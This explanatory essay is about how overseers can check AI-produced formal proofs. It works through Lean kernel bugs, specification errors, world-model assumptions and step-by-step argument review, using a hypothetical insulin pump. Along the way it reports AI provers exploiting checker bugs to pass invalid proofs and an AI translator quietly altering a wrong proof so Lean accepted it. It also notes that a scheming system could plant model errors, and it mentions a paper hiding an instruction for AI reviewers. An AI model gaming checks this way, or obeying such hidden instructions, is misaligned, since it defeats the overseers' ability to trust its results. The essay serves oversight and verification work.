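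All three routes needed deliberately constructed input. Lean's developers say in the notes for version 4.34.0 that these routes matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for people who only compile their own code. An AI system's proof should count as coming from an untrusted source even if nobody suspects the system of scheming. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let a tactic called `apply?` report success for a theorem that had never been through the normal kernel check. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, depended on this bug. Developers train such provers by rewarding them for proofs that pass, so training will tend to find proofs that pass whether or not they are valid.

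A proof checker's display can be wrong even when its kernel is sound. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a few nonsensical lines with Lean's blue ticks beside them, as if Lean had checked a proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, outside the kernel's logic. An engineer who looks only for the tick is therefore trusting a good deal more than the kernel.

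The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site run by Lean, now tests more than thirty checkers on the same proofs. In a late-2026 round, the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean each rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Some newer checkers did worse, and one written in Fortran accepted six. The perfect scores are reassuring about old bugs, since many of the tests exist because a kernel once failed something similar, but they can't be used to estimate how often undiscovered bugs would let an invalid proof pass. lean4lean also wrongly rejected seven of the 150 valid proofs, so a rejection by one kernel is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself show that the proof is bad.

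If three current kernels accept the engineer's proof through Comparator, a kernel bug is no longer the most likely reason for her to be wrong about the pump.

### Whether the statement is the intended one

The kernel checks a formal statement, and a person has to compare it with what she meant. A theorem from first-year calculus shows how easily they come apart. The extreme value theorem states that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a maximum somewhere in that interval. In Lean it can look like this:

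```lean
theorem evt (f : ℝ → ℝ) (a b : ℝ) (hab : a ≤ b)
    (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Icc a b)) :
    ∃ c ∈ Set.Icc a b, ∀ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, f x ≤ f c
```

The formal statement is faithful to the informal one. `Set.Icc a b` is the interval from *a* to *b* with both ends included. The first two lines contain the hypotheses, that *a* is no greater than *b* and that *f* is continuous on the interval. The last line contains the conclusion, that there is a point *c* in the interval such that *f*(*x*) is at most *f*(*c*) for every *x* in the interval.

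Now suppose whoever wrote the statement left out the `ContinuousOn` line. The statement is then false. Take *f*(*x*) = 1/*x* on the interval from 0 to 1. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the function has a value everywhere on the interval, but it grows without limit as *x* approaches 0 and has no maximum. A sound kernel will never accept a proof of this version, so the AI system will fail to prove it or, better, will report the counterexample. The overseer loses time but does not accept a false statement.

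The dangerous version has every hypothesis in place and swaps the two halves of the conclusion:

```lean
    ∀ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, ∃ c ∈ Set.Icc a b, f x ≤ f c
```

This means that for every *x* there is some *c*, which may now depend on *x*, with *f*(*x*) at most *f*(*c*). Choosing *c* = *x* proves this for every function, continuous or not. The proof takes one line and every kernel accepts it, but it establishes nothing about maxima. The two conclusions look almost the same on a quick reading.

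The pump's specification has a fault of this kind. The requirement is that the code never commands more than the limit "in any one hour". Take a patient whose limit is 10 units, and let *d*(*t*) be the insulin commanded in minute *t*, counting from midnight. The AI system wrote the rule for clock hours:

*d*(60*h*) + *d*(60*h* + 1) + … + *d*(60*h* + 59) ≤ 10, for every whole number *h*.

That covers the hour from one o'clock to two o'clock, the hour from two to three, and so on. It permits 10 units at 1:59 and another 10 at 2:00, which is 20 units within two minutes. The requirement was about any sixty minutes in a row:

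*d*(*s*) + *d*(*s* + 1) + … + *d*(*s* + 59) ≤ 10, for every minute *s*.

Any sixty-minute stretch overlaps at most two clock hours, so the first rule guarantees that the patient never gets more than 20 units in any sixty minutes. But in the written argument for version 5, the conclusion that a patient has at least 40 minutes before a dangerous low depends on an hour's insulin staying within the limit. If she got double that amount at once, she could have much less time. The proof is valid, and the code may never give such a dose, but the engineer can't rule it out from the proof.

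The bench test might not have shown it either. If the laboratory added up each pump's insulin by the clock hour, fifty pumps could all have passed while breaking the rule she wanted. Two seemingly separate pieces of evidence would then have depended on the same misreading.

### What audits of formal statements have found

Errors like these appear even in the benchmarks that researchers use to compare AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks, ranging from 100 to 5,560 problems, and their forks (copies modified by other groups), for a total of 13 variants and about 10,000 problems. They wrote programs to look for known hazards, such as a division with no guard against a zero divisor. When a program found one, it tried to prove that the hazard couldn't arise in that problem, and reported the hazard only if it failed.

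The programs produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 have a certificate that a computer can check, such as values that disprove the supposed theorem or a proof that its hypotheses can never all hold. These counts are not error rates, and dividing 4,833 by 10,000 would not give one. Several of the variants are copies of the same benchmark, so one faulty problem can count many times. Some of the findings without a certificate are also false alarms, where a safeguard was present in a form that the program didn't detect.

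Many of the hazards come from the way Lean treats operations that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Lean defines division by zero as zero. It also gives 2 − 3 = 0 when the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because no natural number is below zero. Someone writing a specification for the insulin pump could easily miss this. Suppose the dosing rule is that the patient's remaining allowance, the limit minus the insulin already given, must be at least zero. If the amounts are natural numbers, the rule holds however much insulin the pump gives. A patient with a limit of 10 who has received 50 has an allowance of 10 − 50, which Lean evaluates as 0, so the proof still succeeds.

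Other faults take mathematical knowledge to notice. The formal version of one textbook exercise about vector spaces omitted the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. Another problem asked for an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version kept only the inequality. An earlier version of a problem in the CombiBench collection assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than *N*, but counted zero as a period. Every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence could satisfy the assumption, and any conclusion followed from it. In another case, the original problem had two variables swapped before anyone translated it.

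Ammanamanchi and colleagues show, on corrected subsets of the problems, that such defects can lower a prover's score as well as raise it. Defects that raise it are much worse for an overseer, because a statement that is too weak gives her a successful proof of something she didn't ask for. One that is too strong or false only leaves her with a failed proof.

A translator can also be least faithful on incorrect steps, where faithfulness matters most. When LeanSide translated written reasoning into Lean, it was unfaithful on 2% of correct steps and 18% of incorrect ones. An incorrect step has no valid proof, so a translator meant to produce something Lean will accept has an incentive to change the step.

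### The Navier–Stokes formalisation

The same thing can happen to a whole paper. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow obeying them could develop infinite values in finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for an answer since 2000. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a case of blow-up. The company released a 166-page written proof and a repository of Lean code, which it described as a formalisation of the results in that paper and in a companion paper on the related Euler equation.

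Mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the proof was technically correct but could learn little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. The Kernel Arena's test suite includes a file named navier-stokes-euler, which appears to be OpenAI's formalisation. The official Lean kernel accepts the file in about eleven minutes of computing time, and nanoda, another checker, also accepts it. A third, lean4lean, rejects it, and the Arena counts this among lean4lean's seven errors.

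Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that Lean has not verified the original paper. They start with a small example, the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this claim, which factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The model returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only the wrong proof and was told that its "translation" had passed would think that the wrong proof was right.

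They then compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code. One of the paper's lemmas concerns an operation *N*, which takes the derivative of a smooth periodic function *F* in a fixed direction, and its inverse *N*⁻¹, which undoes this. Write ‖*G*‖ᵣ for the largest size that *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* reaches. The paper claims that for every *m* there is a constant *C* with

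‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄.

The closest theorem in the Lean code has *m* + 5 on the right-hand side and a different constant. The paper's bound needs control of four extra derivatives of *F* and the Lean bound needs five, so Lean has checked a weaker claim.

The difference comes from how each proof sums an infinite series. Both split *F* into waves, each with a frequency *k* that is a pair of whole numbers. Undoing *N* can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can enlarge it by about (1 + |*k*|)ᵐ. The paper uses control of *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, which keeps the original wave below a multiple of (1 + |*k*|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Multiplying these together leaves (1 + |*k*|)⁻³. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets a fourth power instead of a third. In two dimensions the sum is finite for any power above 2, so the paper's argument looks adequate here, and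 since *F* has derivatives of every order, the choice of bound may make no difference to the final theorem. The mismatch is therefore probably harmless, but showing this takes a separate mathematical argument that Lean did not check.

In their other main example, the Lean version differs more from the paper. To show that two solutions of a certain problem must be identical, OpenAI's proof bounds a quantity involving the pressure. The paper's bound depends on only one measure of how far apart the two solutions are. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply the difference between them varies from place to place, and the paper's bound can't be derived from it using what the paper has established at that point. The arguments also differ, because the paper cites a theorem from the literature that the Lean code doesn't use. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every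 moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment.

Bastounis and colleagues explain why this happens. The AI system writes a Lean proof using the paper as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. No part of this process checks whether the proof still follows the paper's reasoning. If a step in the paper is wrong, the system has to depart from that step to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

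They also offer a theoretical result: resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program. Their result likewise concerns methods that must work on every possible text, so it rules out a perfect general translator. It is still possible to check a given translation of a given lemma, as they did themselves.

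Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. They looked closely at only two places in the paper, and they based their view that the Euler formalisation probably has substantial mistranslations on preliminary checks. According to the German radio report *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* (Deutschlandfunk Nova), OpenAI has confirmed that the written proof and the Lean code don't match, and independent researchers are still examining the solution.

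"The theorem is proved" and "the written proof is right" are separate claims. Lean's acceptance supports the first, provided the final theorem in the code states the problem faithfully. The second still needs mathematicians to read the paper, or a translation that someone has checked lemma by lemma. Which one an overseer needs depends on how she will use the result. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in her own work needs that lemma to be right, and the Lean code contains only the five-derivative version. The pump engineer mostly needs the theorem. If Lean has proved the right statement about the dosing code, the code stays within the limit even if the AI system's English commentary on its proof is muddled.

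She would have a problem only if she relied on the commentary. Suppose that, according to the commentary, a routine called the scheduler enforces the limit, but the Lean proof depends on a later check just before the pump's motor runs. A programmer who reads the commentary might remove that check as redundant. Lean will reject the proof if the company reruns it after every change, and nobody will be hurt. But if the company keeps using the old certificate, it will release the next version with nothing enforcing the limit.

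### Testing a formal statement

The engineer can test a formal statement much as she would test a program. The simplest method is to write down some dosing schedules, mark the ones the rule ought to forbid, and have Lean apply the rule to each. A schedule with 10 units at 1:59 and 10 at 2:00 exposes the error in the clock-hour wording. But someone who wrote the rule incorrectly probably wouldn't think to test that schedule.

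An AI system can help by finding the extreme cases that a formal rule permits. She could ask it for the most insulin the rule allows within ten minutes. The answer is 20 units, which she can see is wrong without knowing any Lean. For the allowance rule with natural numbers, there would be no maximum. She still has to choose the right quantity to maximize, because a rule can keep ten-minute totals safe and still permit something bad over a whole night.

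She can also have a colleague break the dosing program on purpose, so that it gives a double dose around the turn of the hour. The AI system then tries to prove the same theorem about the altered program. If it succeeds, the theorem doesn't forbid double doses. This is a good way to find statements that are too weak, but it only covers the kinds of errors that somebody thinks to introduce.

To test whether a statement is vacuously true, she should ask for one realistic patient and one realistic day that together satisfy all the hypotheses. If no such case exists, the theorem applies to nobody. She should also have the AI system try to disprove the statement, which would have caught the missing continuity condition. The programs that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote automate some of this by searching for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. They take little compute and give the same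 answer every time, but they can't check whether a statement captures what its author meant. AI reviewers can attempt that, but a person has to confirm what they report.

Two authors can write the statement separately and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If one version refers to clock hours and the other to any sixty minutes, the proof will fail, and a schedule that satisfies only one of them will show why. Even versions that mathematicians would treat as interchangeable need such a proof, such as the two definitions of a "perfect set" that Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite from successive versions of one benchmark. The test catches mistakes made by only one author but misses anything both misread in the same way, which is quite likely if both are copies of one AI model.

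Another common check is back-translation, in which a person or AI system that hasn't seen the requirement puts the formal statement into plain English. This works if the translation is "between one o'clock and two o'clock", but not if it is "in any hour", because that is the ambiguous phrase the engineer started with, and she will read it as she did before. Bastounis and colleagues raise a similar objection to translating whole Lean proofs back into prose, since somebody then has to show that the new translation is faithful. For a 166-page proof, that is a great deal of work. If the statement fits on a page, the engineer can go through it and the definitions it relies on, symbol by symbol, with someone who knows Lean. She should do this whatever the other tests show.

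These checks will not help if the requirement itself is wrong. Insulin stays in the body longer when the kidneys are failing, so a limit based on body weight alone may be too high for a patient with kidney disease. The formal statement would still match the requirement, the examples would all give the expected results, and the two authors would agree.

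## From a proof about a model to a claim about the world

Suppose the engineer corrects the specification to cover any sixty minutes in a row, and the AI system proves the new statement. She now knows something about the numbers that a program computes. The dose a patient receives also depends on a motor, a cartridge of insulin, a glucose sensor and the patient's body. A Lean proof can't be about any of those directly. It can only be about mathematical objects that somebody has chosen to represent them, which together make up a model. Every proof that a machine is safe is a proof about such a model.

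### What the model has to get right

The proof establishes that every possible run of the model obeys the specification. The engineer can conclude that the pump is safe only if two further claims are true, and Lean can't check either of them. The first is that the model allows for everything the real pump can do, at least in the respects the specification covers. The second is that anything that obeys the specification is harmless.

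The hardware can make the first claim false even when the code does exactly what the theorem requires. Insulin usually contains 100 units per millilitre, so the pump delivers 10 units by pushing out 0.1 ml. If a patient loads a cartridge of stronger insulin with 200 units per millilitre, the same push delivers 20 units, even though every number in the program is still within the limit. Similarly, if the pump's clock runs fast and counts an hour every 50 minutes, the patient can receive a full hour's allowance every 50 minutes.

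Wrong inputs are harder to notice. Suppose that after a hot shower the glucose sensor reports 12 mmol/l for a patient whose blood sugar is really 5. The code gives insulin that the patient doesn't need, up to the limit. The theorem still holds, since it covers every possible reading, but the written argument for version 5 fails because it relied on the pump's alarm, which uses the same sensor. Body weight is also an input, so a nurse who enters 154 pounds as 154 kilograms gives a 70-kilogram patient a limit 2.2 times what it should be.

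The model's environment includes the patient, whose blood sugar may fall faster after a long run than the argument assumes. The definition of harm is also incomplete, because the specification forbids only too much insulin. A pump that never delivered insulin would satisfy it and could put someone with type 1 diabetes in hospital within days.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. (This kind of kernel controls access to memory and the processor, and is unrelated to Lean's kernel.) According to *What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4's developers, the proof covers the C code and, on some processors, the machine code. It assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly on ARM processors are correct, and leaves out about 1,200 lines that run at startup. It also assumes that the hardware works as specified and that no other device overwrites the kernel's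 memory.

The developers' proof that secrets don't leak assumes that their hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. They know this assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. The theorem is valid for the channels in the model, but someone who measures how long the kernel takes to respond may still learn a secret.

A list like this saves a reviewer a lot of work, because she can examine a few specific claims instead of thousands of lines of code. She still has to judge whether the proved properties are the ones she cares about, and the seL4 project warns that users may expect behaviour that none of these properties covers.

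### Where verified software has failed

Two studies searched for faults in software that already had proofs of correctness. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several computers. They read the code, made the network drop and duplicate messages, and checked each system for bugs they had found in the others. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate.

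Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in the verified systems, none of them in a protocol. Eleven were in the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the tools around the verifier. A year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use included 12 protocol bugs. The researchers warn against comparing the total counts, since the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

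Verdi's shim layer assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, and the server crashed when it got half. Another Verdi server could crash when a second computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that crashed came from verified code and was logically correct, but it ran out of stack memory, which the proof didn't cover. In IronFleet, a program that managed the build stopped reading the verifier's output too early and missed the message that the prover had crashed, so it reported success for any program.

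IronFleet's specification also didn't require the system to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the code to remove its protection against duplicates, and it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't regard this requirement as part of the property they were proving. The original code did remove duplicates, so nothing went wrong in practice, but a later programmer could have broken this protection without failing verification.

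Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 compilers, the programs that turn C code into machine instructions. Their tool generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a machine-checked proof, but six bugs in its front end, which the proof didn't cover, still made it silently produce wrong code. Two more bugs came from its model of the PowerPC processor. The model set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert could produce instructions that the real processor can't represent. The next program in the chain rejected these instructions, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

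Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers they tested, but none in CompCert's middle stages, which the proof covered. Partly because of their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. The researchers then used about six years of processor time to test the version under development in early 2011, and found no case where it produced wrong code.

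| What went wrong | Where it lay | A comparable fault in the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi expected a whole request from one read | Unverified code next to the proved program | The sensor's software passes on half a reading |
| Verdi ran out of stack memory | A resource missing from the model | The battery can't power the motor for a large dose |
| IronFleet's rules allowed duplicate requests | Specification | The rules let the pump repeat a dose after a lost confirmation |
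| IronFleet's build program missed a crash | Tool around the verifier | The release script ignores an error from Lean |
| CompCert's processor accepted oversized numbers | Model of the hardware | The modelled motor has no maximum speed |

More recently, Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* described faults in programs based on Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. Nobody had verified these programs, and the faults were places where the code departed from the specification. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, the case is a reason for caution when a product is said to have "a formally verified design", since the verification may not cover the code.

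Both older studies suggest that an overseer should concentrate her own effort where proved code meets everything else. In the three distributed systems, the code at this boundary was usually a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for it that detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. They designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the tests would probably do less well on new ones.

The developers of seL4 advise anyone worried about their proof to worry about its assumptions first, because the proof checker is much less likely to be wrong. This advice is reasonable for a proof that people built over years to understand their own system. It is less safe as a general rule, because in 2026 Lean's kernel accepted false proofs that people using AI systems had deliberately searched for.

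### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about an operating system can often be useful without modeling the people who use it, but a proof about an AI system that doses insulin or drives a car has to model much more of the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems that come with such proofs. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, because conditions change and people may try to make the system fail. Their approach requires three components.

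The first is a world model, which has to predict the effects of anything the AI system does, in enough detail to express what people want to prevent. For the pump, it would cover the motor, the sensor, the way the body absorbs insulin, and the patient's meals and exercise. It should also represent uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still.

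A safety specification then states, in terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable. It might require that blood sugar never stay below 3 mmol/l for more than ten minutes, which is much closer to what the engineer cares about than a limit on commanded doses. Lastly, a verifier must provide a guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification within the world model. A proof is the clearest example, but a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure would also count, as would a search of possible situations with a known bound on how much remained unsearched.

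A probabilistic guarantee for the pump might state that, for every patient the model allows, the chance of a severe low within a year is at most one in a million. This is still a claim about the model, so the overseer has to allow for the model being wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to do this. Suppose the specification covers *n* steps, and at each step the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε*. If the system provably obeys the specification in the model, it will obey it in the real world with probability at least

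(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

Version 5 adjusts the dose every five minutes, which is 288 steps a day and 105,120 a year. For one patient, the formula gives:

| Chance that the model is wrong at each step | Guarantee for a day | Guarantee for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.997% | 99% |

These figures are lower limits, and the pump could do much better, because most errors in a model hurt nobody. In the middle row, the allowance for errors in the model is 10% a year, so reducing the chance of failure inside the model from one in a million to zero would barely change the total. The proof can't supply *ε*, which has to come from evidence about real pumps and patients. *ε* also has to hold for each patient, since an average over everyone would hide a patient with failing kidneys for whom the model is wrong most of the time.

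The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme that Dalrymple launched on these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", which would allow its actions only with a mathematical guarantee. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, and that £18 million meant for training specialised AI models would instead go to software tools for modelling and proof.

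ARIA has also dropped a planned second phase of projects on controlling physical equipment, and its first focus is now cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to demonstrate the tools. A firewall is a much easier case than an insulin pump, because everything it has to check arrives as a string of bits. ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that modelling the physical world failed. But it means that by the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish, few results may show whether the approach works outside computers.

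### Can anyone write a good enough model?

Critics doubt that anyone can model people or biology accurately enough for a proof about them to be very useful. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable, and they note that even someone with a perfect knowledge of physics couldn't tell whether a molecule is toxic without further facts about human cells.

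Their main reply is to make the model conservative. It can allow any meal at any time, within some range, rather than predict when a patient will eat. The verifier must then show that the pump is safe in every case. But a cautious model can rule out useful behaviour. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 1 mmol/l in some patients and by 4 in others. If the pump can't distinguish between them, a dose that is safe for everyone is only a quarter of what the least sensitive patients could safely take, and their blood sugar will run high after meals. The engineer could measure each patient's sensitivity and prove a separate limit for each, but the proof would then also assume that the measurements are accurate.

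Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that AI systems can be dangerous only if they can plan reliably in the real world, which would show that accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, perhaps after several attempts, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. A system could be very good at finding such plans and still be unable to produce the model that the proof requires.

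They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it is an advantage over a vague assurance that version 5 "performed well". But some methods need much less detailed assumptions than others. For example, nurses at the bedside in a hospital trial can catch a dangerous fall in blood sugar that nobody knew how to model.

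The specification has a similar difficulty, because nobody has a general formal definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who takes it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may work until a system optimises for it. If the only rule for the pump is to avoid low readings, the software can comply by keeping everyone's blood sugar high.

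The best answer here is to choose narrow domains. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that provably can't be accessed without the right credentials. Neither requires a theory of harm, but each rules out only the bad outcome its designers chose. For the pump, the engineer can write separate rules for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and missed doses, but she still needs a doctor to decide whether those rules are enough.

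The objection most specific to AI is that an AI may write the model. Since experts can't model every complex system by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help, either by writing models as programs or by learning them from data. They acknowledge that learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. Suppose the AI system that proposed version 5 also wrote the model of how patients respond to insulin, having learned from data that included almost no kidney patients. It would then make the same mistake in the dosing code and in the model, and the proof would succeed because the two agree. Searching for code that performs well in the model makes this problem worse, as it does with any imperfect test. A scheming system could also introduce such errors on purpose.

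*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish a world model's safety, because errors at many stages can carry through into decisions and persist when the model updates. Averaged over past data, *ε* can also look very small if the model is wrong only on the few occasions when a patient is in danger.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI systems should learn models that people can also analyse formally, and cites earlier work measuring how far a simplified model departed from the original. The paper presents this as a research vision, so it is early to rely on it. In the meantime, an overseer can have somebody else write the model, or compare the AI system's model with published ones and investigate any differences. She can also test the system's model on kinds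 of patients missing from its training data.

### Detecting a failed assumption

If an assumption might fail after release, the machine can monitor for signs of failure. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car continually checks whether conditions still match its world model and, if they don't, switches to a backup that satisfies a smaller set of safety rules. Ammann includes the same kind of monitoring in ARIA's plans.

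Version 5 could compare each glucose reading with the range its model had predicted, and return to version 4's dosing after several readings in a row fall outside that range. This might catch the stronger insulin, because blood sugar would fall faster than the model predicts. But according to the written argument, a patient has at least 40 minutes at the dose limit, and twice the insulin could cut that to about 20. If the monitor needs 15 minutes of readings to detect the change reliably, the patient has 5 minutes left to eat some sugar, and the pump can't remove insulin that is already under the skin.

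The monitor would be much worse at detecting a faulty sensor, since the sensor is its only source of information. A reading that drifts slowly upwards may stay within the predicted range. To catch this drift, somebody has to measure blood sugar another way, such as with a finger-prick test.

Before she relies on the proof, the engineer should write down its assumptions. She can find most of them by taking each quantity in the theorem and asking what physical thing it stands for, and what keeps the two equal. She should then do the same for the written argument, and add whatever the code needs in order to run, such as the compiler, the processor and the battery. An AI system may be good at suggesting items she has missed, but the system that wrote the proof shouldn't be the one to confirm them. Each assumption needs a named person to check it and a sign by which someone would notice that it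 had failed. Part of her list might look like this:

| Assumption | Who checks it | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| The motor delivers the commanded volume | Mechanical engineer, by weighing what comes out | A position sensor on the motor disagrees with the command |
| The cartridge holds 100 units per millilitre | Cartridge designer and pharmacist | Blood sugar falls faster than predicted |
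| The glucose sensor is accurate enough | Sensor team, with blood tests, including after hot showers | A finger-prick test disagrees |
| The body weight is right and in kilograms | Nurse, when setting up the pump | The weight is implausible for the patient's age and height |
| The clock keeps time | Electronics engineer | A second clock disagrees |
| The machine code matches the program in the proof | Software engineer who didn't work on version 5 | The device and the Lean version give different doses for the same inputs |
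| A dangerous fall takes at least 40 minutes | Diabetes specialist | Nurses in a hospital trial measure a faster one |
| The patient hears the alarm and eats | Specialist in how people use devices | Nobody responds to the alarm |

Where it is safe, she should have someone deliberately break each assumption, for instance by feeding the pump false readings on the bench, to see whether the sign appears. How many tests it takes to trust an assumption is a statistical question. She should also recheck the list whenever something on it changes, because a new sensor supplier can undermine the argument for the pump even if the code stays the same.

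The most urgent rows are those where the first sign of failure would be an injured patient. The cartridge is one of them, because the first sign would be a fast fall in blood sugar, which is the harm she wants to prevent. She could add a printed warning and hope that people read it, or change the design so that only cartridges of the standard strength fit the pump. If she changes the design, she still has to check that nobody can refill a standard cartridge with the stronger insulin.

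## Judging an argument step by step

Version 5 came with a written argument that its dose limit protects patients. The argument is in ordinary English, so Lean can't check it, and the engineer has to go through it herself.

### Taking the argument apart

She should start by restating the conclusion so that it could turn out to be false. "The limit protects patients" is unclear about which patients it protects and from what. She could test whether someone with normal blood sugar can stop it from falling to a dangerous level if the pump gives as much insulin as the limit allows. This claim is narrower than the original sounded. It leaves out patients whose blood sugar is already a little low, and it doesn't compare version 5 with version 4, which is the choice she faces.

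Next she lists the premises, including any the argument needs but doesn't state, and notes whether each was observed, assumed or supplied only by the AI system. She should first check those supplied only by the system, which may be true but have no evidence behind them yet except the system's claim. A citation doesn't count as evidence until someone has opened the source, because the source may not exist. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 of those published in early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

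Suppose that normal blood sugar is 5 mmol/l, the dangerous level is 3, and the alarm sounds at 4. Her list might look like this:

| Premise | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The code never commands more than the limit in any sixty minutes | Proved in Lean, for the program |
| At the limit, a fall from 5 to 3 takes at least 40 minutes | Supplied only by the AI system |
| The alarm sounds when the sensor reads 4 | Observed on the bench |
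| A patient who hears the alarm eats some sugar | Assumed |
| The sugar works in time | Missing from the argument; the engineer added it |

She then tests each inference by trying to imagine a case where the premises are true but the conclusion is false. Suppose a patient's blood sugar falls steadily from 5 to 3 in 40 minutes, passing 4 after 20. The sensor sits under the skin and its readings lag behind the blood by, say, 10 minutes, so the alarm sounds at 30 minutes. The patient eats sugar at once, but it takes 15 minutes to act. By then, blood sugar has been below 3 for five minutes.

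Everything the AI system wrote is true of this patient. The fall took 40 minutes, the alarm came first, and there was time to eat. But the step from "the patient has time to eat" to "the patient is safe" doesn't follow. The engineer can repair the argument by setting the alarm at 4.5. The alarm would then sound at 20 minutes and the sugar would take effect at 35, with five minutes to spare, although patients would get more false alarms.

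Considerations that the argument leaves out are harder to find, because nothing on the page points to them. One method is to suppose that a patient has died a year after the release, even though the code kept to the limit, and ask how it happened. This can reveal problems that don't contradict anything in the argument. The engineer might notice that the limit is hourly and that the argument follows only one hour of insulin. The pump could give the full allowance again in the second and third hours, and insulin keeps working for several hours, so the sugar that was enough after the first hour may not be enough after the third. A nurse might think of patients who drink, because alcohol makes it harder for the liver to release sugar.

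Another AI system may be good at suggesting such cases, but it should get the argument as plain text. Retraction Watch reports that a published paper contained a hidden instruction, in tiny letters that matched the colour of a graph, telling AI reviewers to give it a good review.

### How small errors accumulate

The pump argument is short. An AI system can easily write one with a hundred steps, each of which looks fine. If each step is 99% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

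0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. To raise that chance to 95%, each step would have to be about 99.95% likely to be right, and few people can tell a 99% step from a 99.95% step by reading it. The conclusion may still be true even if a step is wrong.

The 37% figure is a reasonable guess for a long argument made of unrelated steps, but it assumes that errors in the steps are independent. If a single misunderstanding would cause all the errors, the steps would be either all right or all wrong, and the chance that all 100 are right could be as high as 99%. If no two errors ever occurred together, that chance could be zero.

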